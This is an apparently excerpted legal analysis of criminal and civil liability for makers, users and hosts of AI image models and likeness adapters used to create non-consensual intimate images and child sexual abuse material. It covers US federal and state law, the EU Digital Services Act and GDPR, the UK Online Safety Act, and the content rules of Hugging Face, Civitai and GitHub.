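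When an image shows an invented child, prosecutors can use obscenity law. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscene material, which the Supreme Court defines with a three-part test. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex. The work must also depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A federal statute, section 1466A, makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess obscene depictions of minors, even if the child isn't real. Producing or distributing them carries five to 20 years in prison.

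That statute reaches well beyond photorealistic images. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court in March to review a client's conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. But a jury has to find each picture obscene, so these cases are less predictable than cases about real children.

### Keeping the images at home

The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. It later refused to extend that right to CSAM showing real children. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide in *United States v. Anderegg* which rule applies to generated images.

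Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added software components that let it depict human anatomy it otherwise couldn't. He then allegedly generated hundreds of sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and separately with transferring obscene material to a minor. None of the charges concerns the components he allegedly added.

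The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court agreed. In its view, *Stanley* protects home possession, and *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected the government's reasons for treating virtual images like real ones. The judges admitted to "some concerns" about the limits set by those cases but said only the Supreme Court could change them. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), one judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

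The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it leaves the other charges in place, so it is narrower than headlines about "protected" AI abuse images suggest. Oddly, a person in those states may have a right to keep an image at home even though generating it there was a felony. The government also conceded that the images couldn't be linked to an actual child, which it would have no reason to concede about images from an adapter trained on photographs of a known abuse victim.

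### When supplying a model assists a crime

Since no federal offense covers making or supplying an abusive model, prosecutors must rely on the general rules about aiding crimes. Someone who aids a federal crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The prosecution must prove that somebody committed the crime, and that the helper did something to further it and intended it to succeed.

The last requirement protects many makers of adult likeness adapters. If the user keeps the pictures private, there is no federal crime to aid. If the user publishes them, the maker must have intended to help with the publication, and may not have known that this user existed. The maker of a CSAM adapter is easier to hold liable, because generating the images can itself be a federal crime.

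Conspiracy requires an agreement, and a sale can be evidence of one. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers weren't conspirators merely because they knew what their customers were doing. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully use and had encouraged him to buy in bulk. Uploading an adapter for anyone to download seems closer to *Falcone*, while making one for a paying customer who has described the illegal images he wants seems closer to *Direct Sales*.

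Federal law also punishes advertising CSAM, with a minimum sentence of 15 years in some cases, and promoting or soliciting material while presenting it as CSAM. These rules concern images, so they don't fit a listing that offers only a generator well. They would fit better if the maker also offered to supply pictures. A maker who trained an adapter on abuse photographs must have possessed them, and possession will often be the simplest charge to prove.

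### State laws on tools and helpers

Several states have gone further than Congress, but their laws apply to different people and demand different proof:

| State | Main targets | Key thing to prove | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | People who make, share or possess tools for creating sexual material of minors | The tool was designed for that purpose | In force since July 2025 |
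| Texas | Owners of nudification apps, and sites or payment handlers that facilitate paid fakes | They knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the lack of consent | In force since September 2025 |
| California | People who help others create and disclose sexual deepfakes | They helped knowingly or recklessly | In force since January 2026 |
| Minnesota | Owners of software or services that let users nudify pictures | The tool doesn't depend on the user's technical skill | On hold since October 2026 |

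Tennessee's law is the closest to the British offense on CSAM generators. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 741* (2025) covers "technology, software, or digital tools", which is broad enough to include an adapter. PolicyRisk's *SB 0741* lists the evidence of intent that courts must weigh, such as advertisements, instructions and any real lawful uses. Making such a tool is a Class B felony, which carries at least eight years in prison, compared with a British maximum of five.

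California's AB 621, a 2025 statute, targets businesses that support nudification services. A victim can sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids, the creation and disclosure of sexual deepfakes. If a company receives evidence that it is keeping a deepfake pornography service running and doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes it is liable. This rule works well against payment processors and cloud companies, whose help the service needs every day, but less well against a hub that stores an adapter, because the service no longer needs the hub once it has downloaded the file.

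AB 621 also lets public lawyers bring these cases. San Francisco's city attorney had to rely on California's more general unfair competition statute when he sued 16 nudification websites in 2024. That statute allows such suits over business practices that break other laws, including those on deepfakes and CSAM. One operator, Briver, settled in 2025 by agreeing to pay $100,000 and stop, and several other sites went offline or blocked visitors from California. But those sites made the images themselves and sold them, so the case is little guide to how the law treats a site that only stores models.

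Texas's *S.B. No. 441* defines a nudification application as one "primarily designed and marketed" for making fake intimate images, which leaves out general image editors. The bill also covers websites that recklessly facilitate the production of such images for payment. A hub that ran paid requests like Civitai's old bounties could fall under that rule if it ignored signs that the person depicted hadn't consented. A companion law, HB 581, makes operators liable when people use their sites or apps to create deepfakes of minors, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group.

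Texas also makes it a crime to knowingly produce a sexual deepfake without the person's signed consent, even if nobody else sees it. A developer of a public AI application has a defense if users had to accept terms forbidding such images and the developer took technical steps to prevent them. The steps listed in the law include filtering the training data, which still has some effect after people download the model, unlike a filter on generated images.

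The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 1606* is broader than any of these. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls software or a service from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person. The prohibition applies regardless of the owner's intent or the tool's main purpose. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for up to three times their losses.

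There is an exemption for tools that require substantial "individualized technological or artistic skill" in shaping the output. It presumably protects ordinary photo-editing software. A hub could argue that it also protects a downloadable adapter, since the user must install a base model and combine the two. But installing software isn't the same as shaping a picture, and if a short request then produces the nude, the exemption probably doesn't apply. A hub that runs the model in a browser has an even weaker argument. (The Act leaves in place Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many claims over users' content.)

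Grok's developer, xAI, sued over Minnesota's ban on AI nudification on 27 July, days before it took effect. A federal judge refused to block the ban in September. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put it on hold on 2 October. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). An order against the state's attorney general might not stop victims from bringing their own cases, but few would want to rely on a statute that a court may soon strike down.

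Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024 mainly to protect musicians from voice cloning, fits the hobbyist's adapter better than any of the newer nudification laws. It allows lawsuits against people who distribute software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's likeness, if they know that the person hasn't authorized it. It protects private individuals too, and the likeness doesn't have to be sexual.

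### Does the First Amendment protect a model file?

American courts have treated computer source code as speech since around 2000, partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It is less clear that model weights qualify, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them. A researcher who publishes weights may well be communicating something, but it is hard to say what idea a hobbyist's adapter conveys to the person who downloads it.

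Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate their function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban concerned the program's function. A state could use the same argument to defend a ban on abusive adapters.

A better argument for opponents is that restricting image models also restricts the lawful art, satire and pornography people make with them. According to CBS News, xAI's complaint describes Minnesota's law as a ban on "the tools of visual expression". A court that accepts this argument will probably require the state to show that a narrower law, such as one punishing only the users, wouldn't work. xAI has begun suing users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards. The state can reply that users are often anonymous and that a victim may not learn of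 the images until they have spread.

Minnesota's wording makes the objection stronger. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for nudification apps but calls the statute "ridiculously overbroad". The law has no exception for consent, so a service that makes nudes of a willing customer breaks it. xAI also objects that "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public (Fortune, 2026). Minnesota's definition extends to the inner thigh and buttocks, so an app that puts someone in swimwear could violate the law, whereas the EU's ban doesn't cover such pictures.

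In its response to the lawsuit, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that because xAI had challenged the whole law before anyone enforced it, the company had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. That test is hard to meet when most people whom strangers undress with these tools have plainly not agreed to it. The ACLU of Minnesota supported the bill in *HF 1606* (2026), although the group often opposes restrictions on speech. In 2020, Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against publishing real intimate images, but that law applies only after someone has shared an image without consent.

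No court has yet answered the constitutional question. The trial judge ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. MPR News (2026) quotes him calling the constitutional issues "complex". The Eighth Circuit's order may mean that its judges doubt the law, but they gave no reasons, so the order is weak evidence of their views.

Laws that depend on purpose should be easier to defend, because the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that is integral to a crime. Two Seventh Circuit decisions about medical care show where the limit may lie. Justia's *U.S. 7th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describes one in which the court upheld a ban on aiding and abetting medical treatments that the state had outlawed for minors. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Planned Parenthood Great Northwest v. Commissioner* (2026) describes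 the other, from August 2026, in which the court protected a clinic that gave minors information about abortions that would take place in other states, where they were legal.

By the same logic, a state has a strong case for punishing someone who supplies an adapter intended for making CSAM of real children. Its case is weaker when the supplier helps with something that isn't a crime, such as making fake intimate images of adults in private in a state that permits it. States that want to ban the tool would therefore have a stronger case if they first banned making the images in private, as Texas has.

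### The hobbyist and the user

Suppose the hobbyist and the user in the example both live in the United States, and the woman is an adult. If the user generates sexual images of her without sharing them, the user commits no federal crime but could spend up to a year in jail in Texas. Posting the images is a federal crime if they look real and cause her harm. If she were 15 and the images were sexually explicit, the federal CSAM offenses would apply whether or not anyone else saw them.

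The hobbyist who uploads only the adapter, with ordinary sample pictures and a neutral description, has probably committed no federal crime. A realistic nude among the samples would change that, and messages showing that the hobbyist made the adapter to help someone publish fakes could too. The woman's best claim against the hobbyist depends on where she can sue. Tennessee's ELVIS Act may cover the adapter itself, while under California's law she would have to show that the hobbyist knowingly or recklessly helped someone create and disclose the images. In many other states she could force a website to remove the pictures but would have no comparable way to make it remove the adapter.

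## When is a host liable for models that its users upload?

The woman in the example may never learn who the hobbyist is, but she can see which company hosts the adapter. A claim against that company has to overcome a hosting exemption, a rule that protects hosts from liability for what their users upload, usually on certain conditions. If the host loses the exemption, the case can go ahead, but somebody must still show that the host broke a law.

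American law protects hosts even when they know about harmful material that users upload, while EU law withdraws protection from a host that knows about it and doesn't act. The UK kept an exemption similar to the EU's when it left the EU, but relies mainly on duties that a regulator enforces.

### Section 230 in the United States

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, after two courts reached opposite results about early online services. Cistulli recounts in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that one court declined to treat CompuServe as the publisher of defamatory posts, while another treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its boards. Moderating posts therefore increased a service's risk of liability.

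Section 230 protects a defendant if three things are true:

- It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes practically any website.
- The claim treats it as the "publisher or speaker" of some information, for example by blaming it for not removing a post.
- Somebody else provided that information.

A hub that stores the hobbyist's adapter seems to meet all three conditions. Courts have applied the statute to software as well as messages. In *Ginsberg v. Google* (2022), a federal trial court in California dismissed a claim that Google should have removed the messaging app Telegram from its app store.

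A host doesn't lose this protection when the victim complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man told the company about fake advertisements that carried his phone number, and an appeals court still held the company immune. A hub could likewise ignore the woman's report about the adapter and keep its immunity, although the Take It Down Act would separately require it to remove intimate pictures of her. Its position would be weaker if an employee had promised to delete the file. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), an appeals court let a victim of fake profiles with nude photographs sue over such a promise.

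Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors could charge a hub that knowingly distributed CSAM or intentionally helped someone produce it. Courts have generally limited this exception to prosecutions, so victims can't use it to sue under a criminal statute. The exception doesn't cover state criminal law, and Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. Tennessee's ban on tools for making CSAM may therefore not apply to a hub that only stores what its users upload.

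Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, which could matter for Tennessee's ELVIS Act because that law treats a person's likeness as property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception includes state law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit let a newscaster sue Facebook over the use of her photograph, while the Ninth Circuit has limited the exception to federal rights. A state-law likeness claim against a model hub could therefore survive in the Third Circuit but fail in the Ninth.

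A host loses Section 230 protection for material that it helped to create or develop, which under the material contribution test means contributing to what makes the material unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect the questions or the matching. It did protect the site from liability for discriminatory comments that some users wrote in an open comment box, because the site hadn't asked for them.

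### The Digital Services Act in the European Union

A model hub stores information at its users' request, so it is a hosting service under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Gorwa and Veale were therefore too pessimistic about the DSA when they wrote in early 2024 that model hubs fell "through the cracks" of the leading rules on platforms and on AI.

Article 6 exempts a host from liability if it doesn't know that the stored information is illegal, or if it quickly removes the information or blocks access to it once it knows. A host facing a damages claim can also lose the exemption if it knows facts that make the illegality apparent. The exemption doesn't apply when the uploader acts under the host's authority or control.

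The knowledge has to be about particular material. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a platform doesn't lose its exemption merely by knowing in general that people use it to share illegal files. But a platform can lose the exemption without receiving a complaint if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court gave the example of a marketplace that helps sellers improve or promote particular offers.

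Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every host to have a system for reporting illegal content. A notice should give the exact location of the content and explain why it is illegal. The notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content if a careful host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Under the Act, illegal content includes information that is unlawful because of an activity it relates to, so it isn't limited to pictures.

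The notice system works better against an adapter that depicts one person than against a general image editor that can undress anyone. A woman depicted by an adapter can point to her face in the sample pictures, and perhaps her name on the page, and say that she never agreed to the adapter, which makes publishing it a likely breach of data protection law. A strong notice about the editor is much harder to write, because the host would have to test the editor and decide whether its safeguards were adequate under the AI Act.

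### Very large platforms and everyone else

The DSA's strongest duties apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, these services must assess the risks that their design and use create, including gender-based violence, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits. No model hub appears to be on the Commission's list, which consists mostly of social networks, marketplaces, app stores, pornography sites and search engines.

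On 2 December 2026, the European Commission sent information requests to Google Search, Meta and the two app stores, all of which are on that list. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fueling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal nudification apps. It said app stores are often the main way people reach these apps, and search engines are another. An information request can lead to a formal investigation, but it isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

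Shultz and colleagues, in their October 2026 brief for the think tank Agora Digital, argue that the risk assessment duty misses most of the harm. The 200 websites they examined are small and often outside the EU, and they only have to deal with notices about individual items. Victims must therefore find the material themselves before they can report it. The DSA also sets no fixed deadline for removal. Shultz and colleagues want hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve, and they propose liability for failing to prevent abuse.

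The sample consisted of websites that show or produce intimate images, not model hubs, but the criticism applies at least as well to hubs. Visitor counts can reasonably estimate how many people might see a picture on a social network. They are much less useful for measuring the reach of a downloadable model, since one person can download it, build a website around it and serve thousands of customers who never visit the hub.

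But designating more services might not solve the problem. Google Search is already designated, yet Shultz and colleagues found 47 of its search records still pointing to a deepfake site more than a month after authorities seized it.

### The Online Safety Act in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a user-to-user service is one where users can encounter content that other users have uploaded or created there. The Act defines content to include data of any description. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) applies this definition to sites where people create chatbots for others to use. The letter doesn't mention model hubs, but a public page for sharing adapters fits the definition easily. For the Act to apply, the hub must also have links with the UK, such as a significant number of users there.

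A hub in that position has to assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content swiftly once it learns of it. The duties are heaviest for "priority" offenses, which number more than 130 according to Ofcom (2026). These include sharing intimate images without consent and the main CSAM offenses.

A file is illegal content only if possessing, distributing or similarly handling it is a relevant offense. Supplying an intimate image generator has been a crime in England and Wales since June, so an adapter advertised for undressing women probably qualifies, but the hobbyist's neutrally described adapter may not.

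But the Act also requires hubs to manage the risk that people will use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offense. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), the existing offenses of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and of asking someone to create one are becoming priority offenses. A hub with thousands of likeness adapters would then have to consider what people do with them, even if each file is lawful. The British duty applies to hubs of any size, in proportion to their risk and resources, whereas the EU puts a comparable duty only on very large platforms.

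Ofcom enforces these duties, and the Act doesn't give the woman a general right to sue a hub for breaking them. The most serious consequences are a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and a court order blocking the service in the UK. Civitai, the best-known hub for image models, has withdrawn from the UK, so Ofcom may have less opportunity to test how the Act applies to it.

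### The 48-hour rule

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added a deadline for removing intimate images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes the amendment as ministers proposed it in March. Under that version, the person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a report that identifies the content, declares that it is an intimate image and gives contact details. The service must use proportionate systems designed to remove the content, and anything substantially the same, as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. It can refuse if it considers that the content isn't covered or that the person who reported it had no right to do so.

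The rule became law in April, but no start date appears to be public. Ofcom said in September that it would consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes of practice to reflect the rule. According to Osborne Clarke, a person who doesn't comply with a formal Ofcom decision about intimate images will commit a crime.

Like the American removal duty, the British deadline doesn't cover the adapter, because it depends on the offense of sharing an intimate image. It does cover pictures that are "substantially the same", so it should apply to a cropped copy.

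Ofcom is meanwhile enforcing the duties that already apply. Since 30 September, its codes have recommended that certain higher-risk services compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known intimate images. In October, Ofcom opened its first two investigations under a new program on intimate images, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a log of developments under the Act. The investigations concern an image-hosting service and a content-sharing service for adults, neither of which Ofcom has named.

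### Storing, running, recommending and rewarding

The same hub can be safe in one activity and exposed in another:

| What the hub does | Section 230 (US) | Digital Services Act (EU) | Online Safety Act (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a file | Strong protection, except from federal prosecution | Exempt until it knows the file is illegal and fails to act | Must assess risk and remove illegal files |
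| Runs the model | Doubtful protection for the images | Exemption fits the images poorly | Probably covered if a user built the tool |
| Recommends models | Usually protected, but courts disagree | Exempt if ranking is automatic and neutral | Must include ranking in its risk assessment |
| Rewards requested models | Weak if it encourages unlawful requests | Weak if it helps shape or promote requests | Must include the reward system in its risk assessment |

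Storage is the activity that lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the exemptions, so it raises the fewest difficulties.

Hosted inference is different because the hub's computers make the picture. In the United States, the hub would argue that the hobbyist supplied the adapter, the visitor supplied the request, and its software was a neutral tool that anyone could use lawfully. That argument might succeed for a Hugging Face Space, where a user built the application and the company supplied little more than computing power. It is weaker for a hub with its own image generator, since the hub chose the base model and decided which requests to block. According to Cistulli, whether generative AI systems count as creators of content under Section 230 is a novel question.

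The woman could also avoid the question by suing over the design of the generator. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. They argued that the app's feature for displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because it concerned Snap's own product and not what somebody had posted. A claim that a hub negligently offered an image generator without safeguards is similar, although the woman would still have to prove negligence.

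In the EU, the liability exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act covers information that a user provided. The adapter and the visitor's request qualify, but the finished picture doesn't, so the hub would struggle to claim the exemption for it. The hub's status under the AI Act is a separate question.

In Britain, a host's duties depend on who built the tool. In its letter, Ofcom treats images that a user-made chatbot generates as user-generated content, and a Space that one user builds for others seems similar enough to be treated the same way. If the hub offers only its own generator and visitors can't share the results there, the service may fall outside the main duties. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot isn't regulated if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate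 pornography. A service whose generator can make pornography must at least check its users' ages, but age checks don't protect the women depicted. Osborne Clarke notes that the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, which could close this gap.

Courts disagree most about recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook even though its algorithms had allegedly suggested terrorist material to users. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died imitating a video TikTok had shown her, the Third Circuit held that recommendations can be a platform's own speech. EU law is more settled, because *YouTube and Cyando* allows automatic recommendations. A hub whose staff chose likeness adapters for the front page would find it harder to argue that its role is neutral.

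Rewarding users for uploads is probably the riskiest activity for an American hub. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a company took orders through its website for other people's telephone records, paid outside researchers to obtain them and passed them on to customers, knowing that the law protected the records. The Tenth Circuit refused to apply Section 230 because the company had specifically encouraged what made the material unlawful.

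Civitai's old bounties differ in some respects because customers wrote the requests and set the rewards. A general request form resembles the open comment box in *Roommates.com*, so the hub would probably keep its protection if a few customers misused the form. The hub is much closer to *Accusearch* if it has a category for real people, promotes those requests or takes a share of the payment after seeing that a customer wants fake nudes. For the hub to be liable, the adapter must also be unlawful in some way, since encouraging someone to make a lawful file isn't a legal wrong.

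A host has a weaker claim to the liability exemptions when it runs models or rewards requests, because the exemptions assume that the host only passes on a finished item. A host that generates a picture or helps to commission an adapter has taken part in creating something new.

### Does *Russmedia* apply to adapters of real people?

Data protection law may let a victim hold a host liable despite the EU's liability exemption for hosts. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an unidentified person posted an advertisement in 2018 on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. It falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, and another ruled for Russmedia because it was only a host.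 A third court asked the CJEU for guidance.

The Court ruled on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with the person who posted it. Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, a marketplace in this position must check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another exception in the GDPR applies. It must also take measures against unlawful copying. It can't rely on the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

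The first requirement is that the adapter file contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on models that reproduce a particular individual suggests that an adapter made to depict the woman does.

The hub must also be a controller. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, identifies several facts that mattered in *Russmedia*. The company's terms let it copy, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes, it allowed anonymous advertisements, and it set the parameters for how advertisements reached their audience. Woods thinks the Court listed these as alternatives, although it is unclear how many it takes to make a platform a controller. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) struggled to think of a platform for user content that wouldn't qualify.

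A host that ranks adapters that reproduce real people's likenesses, sorts them by tag and earns money from the people who use them looks much like Russmedia. A host that stores files without ranking them or claiming rights over them has a better argument that it acts only for its users.

The requirement that the data be sensitive is the hardest to meet. Russmedia's advertisement contained a claim about the woman's sex life, but an adapter that draws a person in ordinary clothes doesn't. The GDPR also treats biometric data as sensitive, but only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely, and people use likeness adapters to draw faces rather than to recognize them. The duty to check before publication therefore probably applies if the adapter's page has nude samples or presents it as a way to make sexual images of the person depicted, but probably not if the page describes the adapter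 neutrally and has no such samples.

Even when no sensitive data is involved, a hub that is a controller needs a legal basis for publishing the adapter and has to answer the woman's request for erasure. It can't reply that it only hosts a file the hobbyist uploaded. This seems to be the most useful consequence of *Russmedia* for victims, because the hub is usually easier to find than the uploader.

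*Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), concludes that the ruling can apply to social media platforms that distribute personal content in their own interest. After a report about sensitive data, such a platform must also act against recognizably equivalent posts ("notice and sweep"). A hub might therefore have to look for other copies of an adapter that the woman reports. But the authority says platforms generally can't be required to check private users' posts in advance without a specific reason, because of freedom of expression. Many makers of likeness adapters are private users, so under this reading hubs wouldn't have to do much of the checking that *Russmedia* seems to require.

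It is somewhat uncertain whether the ruling applies under the DSA, because the Court interpreted the DSA's predecessor, which expressly excluded data protection from its scope. Woods points out that the DSA is worded differently, while HmbBfDI expects the same result because the DSA also leaves the GDPR unaffected. HmbBfDI has the better argument, since it would be odd for a law that leaves data protection intact to excuse a host from data protection duties. British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

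The Court's demand for measures against copying is difficult to apply to a hub, whose purpose is to let users download files. Unlike a classified advertisement, an adapter on a download page is useful only if people can copy it. If the hub has no legal basis for publishing the adapter, the only measure that makes much sense is not to offer it.

### Would heavier duties drive out lawful models?

The main argument against heavier duties is that hubs would remove lawful models to protect themselves. A hub earns little or nothing from an obscure free model, but leaving an illegal one online could bring a fine or a lawsuit. Deleting any model that attracts a complaint is therefore cheaper than investigating the complaint, and a researcher whose model is deleted may not have the time or money to object.

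Research models are especially vulnerable because some of them look alarming. The page for a model that detects nude images may use many of the same words as the page for a model that generates them. Researchers building a detector for abusive images may need examples from the generators whose output they want to detect. In 2022, when Hugging Face blocked Yannic Kilcher's model trained on hateful posts, one user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale point out that people could use such a model for research into detecting toxic speech as well as for harassment.

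Cistulli argues that weaker legal protection would hurt small companies most, because they can't afford the lawsuits and compliance work that large competitors can. If small hubs closed, researchers would have fewer places to publish, and the remaining companies' rules would matter more. A hub can also leave a country instead of complying, which cuts off lawful users there too.

The Kilcher case only partly supports this argument. Hugging Face acted under public pressure when it had no content policy for such a case, which shows that hubs can be cautious without a new legal duty.

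The objection is strongest against a duty to screen every upload for what it could produce, since many ordinary image models would fail, and much weaker against a duty to act when a woman reports an adapter made to depict her. Few research projects need a public adapter of a private person who objects to it, and a researcher who does need one can share it privately with her consent. The DSA also gives uploaders some protection against careless removals by requiring hosts to explain their decisions. Larger platforms must also offer an internal appeal, but small ones are exempt, so a researcher whose model is removed from a small hub may have little recourse other than going to court.

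## What do the platforms' own rules forbid, and are they enforced?

A host's contract with the uploader usually lets it remove a model without a new law or a court order. Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub all prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Their rules differ on models that reproduce a real person's face but are not openly sexual. Most of the likeness adapters that researchers have counted fit that description.

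| | Hugging Face | Civitai | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a real person, nothing sexual | No specific ban | Banned | No specific ban |
| Sexual images of a real person | Banned without explicit consent | Banned | Banned without consent |
| Tool for making NCII | No specific rule | Banned if it depicts a real person | Banned if designed for it or promoted for it |
| Sexual content involving minors | Banned | Banned | Banned, along with tools for making it |

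GitHub's rule fits tools best. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* prohibits projects that are designed to make NCII or CSAM, or that encourage or suggest that use. Staff judge each project in context, which can include its configuration, marketing, documentation, outside links and the help its maintainers give. The British intimate image offense also depends on the surrounding circumstances. The hobbyist's neutrally described adapter would probably stay up under GitHub's rule, but a link to a pornographic companion model could be enough to get it removed.

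Hugging Face's policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, bans sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. The company's terms define "content" to include software, so the ban can apply to a model. But an adapter that draws a woman's face isn't obviously sexual content, even if people use it to make sexual images.

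Hugging Face's policy also allows it to moderate material outside the listed categories, with consent as "a core value", according to ConductAtlas. The company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the rules also address consent to how people's identities are represented. Hugging Face could therefore remove the hobbyist's adapter under its existing rules, but it hasn't promised to do so.

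One clause in Hugging Face's content policy concerns what a model could produce. Uploaders must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use their files to generate child sexual exploitation material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which archived the text in August 2026. The archive labels this a rule for Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. Since December 2024, Australia has had an industry standard for platforms that distribute models, which probably explains the clause. The policy doesn't appear to have an equivalent clause for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults.

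Civitai has the strictest rule on real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) bans every model and image of a real person, famous or private, however innocent. It even bans fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Moderators only have to decide whether a model depicts someone real, which is much easier than working out what its maker intended. But the rule also bans harmless models, presumably including ones that people made of themselves.

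### Reporting a model

Hugging Face can remove a file or close the uploader's account, and an uploader who disagrees can complain to the company. The reporting process is less suitable for the woman in the example, because reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That is reasonable for a broken model, but she would have to announce that a tool for making images of her exists, on the site where people can download it. She can email the company's safety team instead, but only if she knows about that option.

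Copyright owners send complaints to a separate address and follow a more formal procedure. If the uploader contests a complaint with a valid counter-notice, the person who complained has 14 business days to take legal action. The woman might be able to use this route against the sexual abuse if the hobbyist trained the adapter on her selfies, since she would normally own the copyright in them.

### How Civitai came to ban real people

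For its first two and a half years, Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual images of them. In 2023, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* reported that users could download a model of a particular woman and a pornographic model from the site, then combine them. Civitai could remove the resulting image if someone posted it there, but it could not control what people made on their own computers.

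Civitai had ways of telling which files depicted real people, including the "person of interest" flag in its own records, which Wagner and Cetinic used in their count. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a notice about real people on some bounty pages. It allowed only "worksafe" images and non-commercial use, and let the person depicted, or their lawyer, ask for the bounty's removal. But most people would never learn that a stranger had requested a model of them.

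Press coverage brought some changes. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai began blocking requests that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms on the day the outlet published an investigation. The block applied only to Civitai's own image generator, not to downloaded models, and a filter for celebrities' names wouldn't recognize the woman in the example.

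Users were also complaining about a new content filter on the generator, linked to its computing supplier. Civitai soon told them that it had found a potential replacement supplier and that NSFW generation might return the next day. If Civitai can switch suppliers that quickly, each supplier has limited influence over it.

In April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find.

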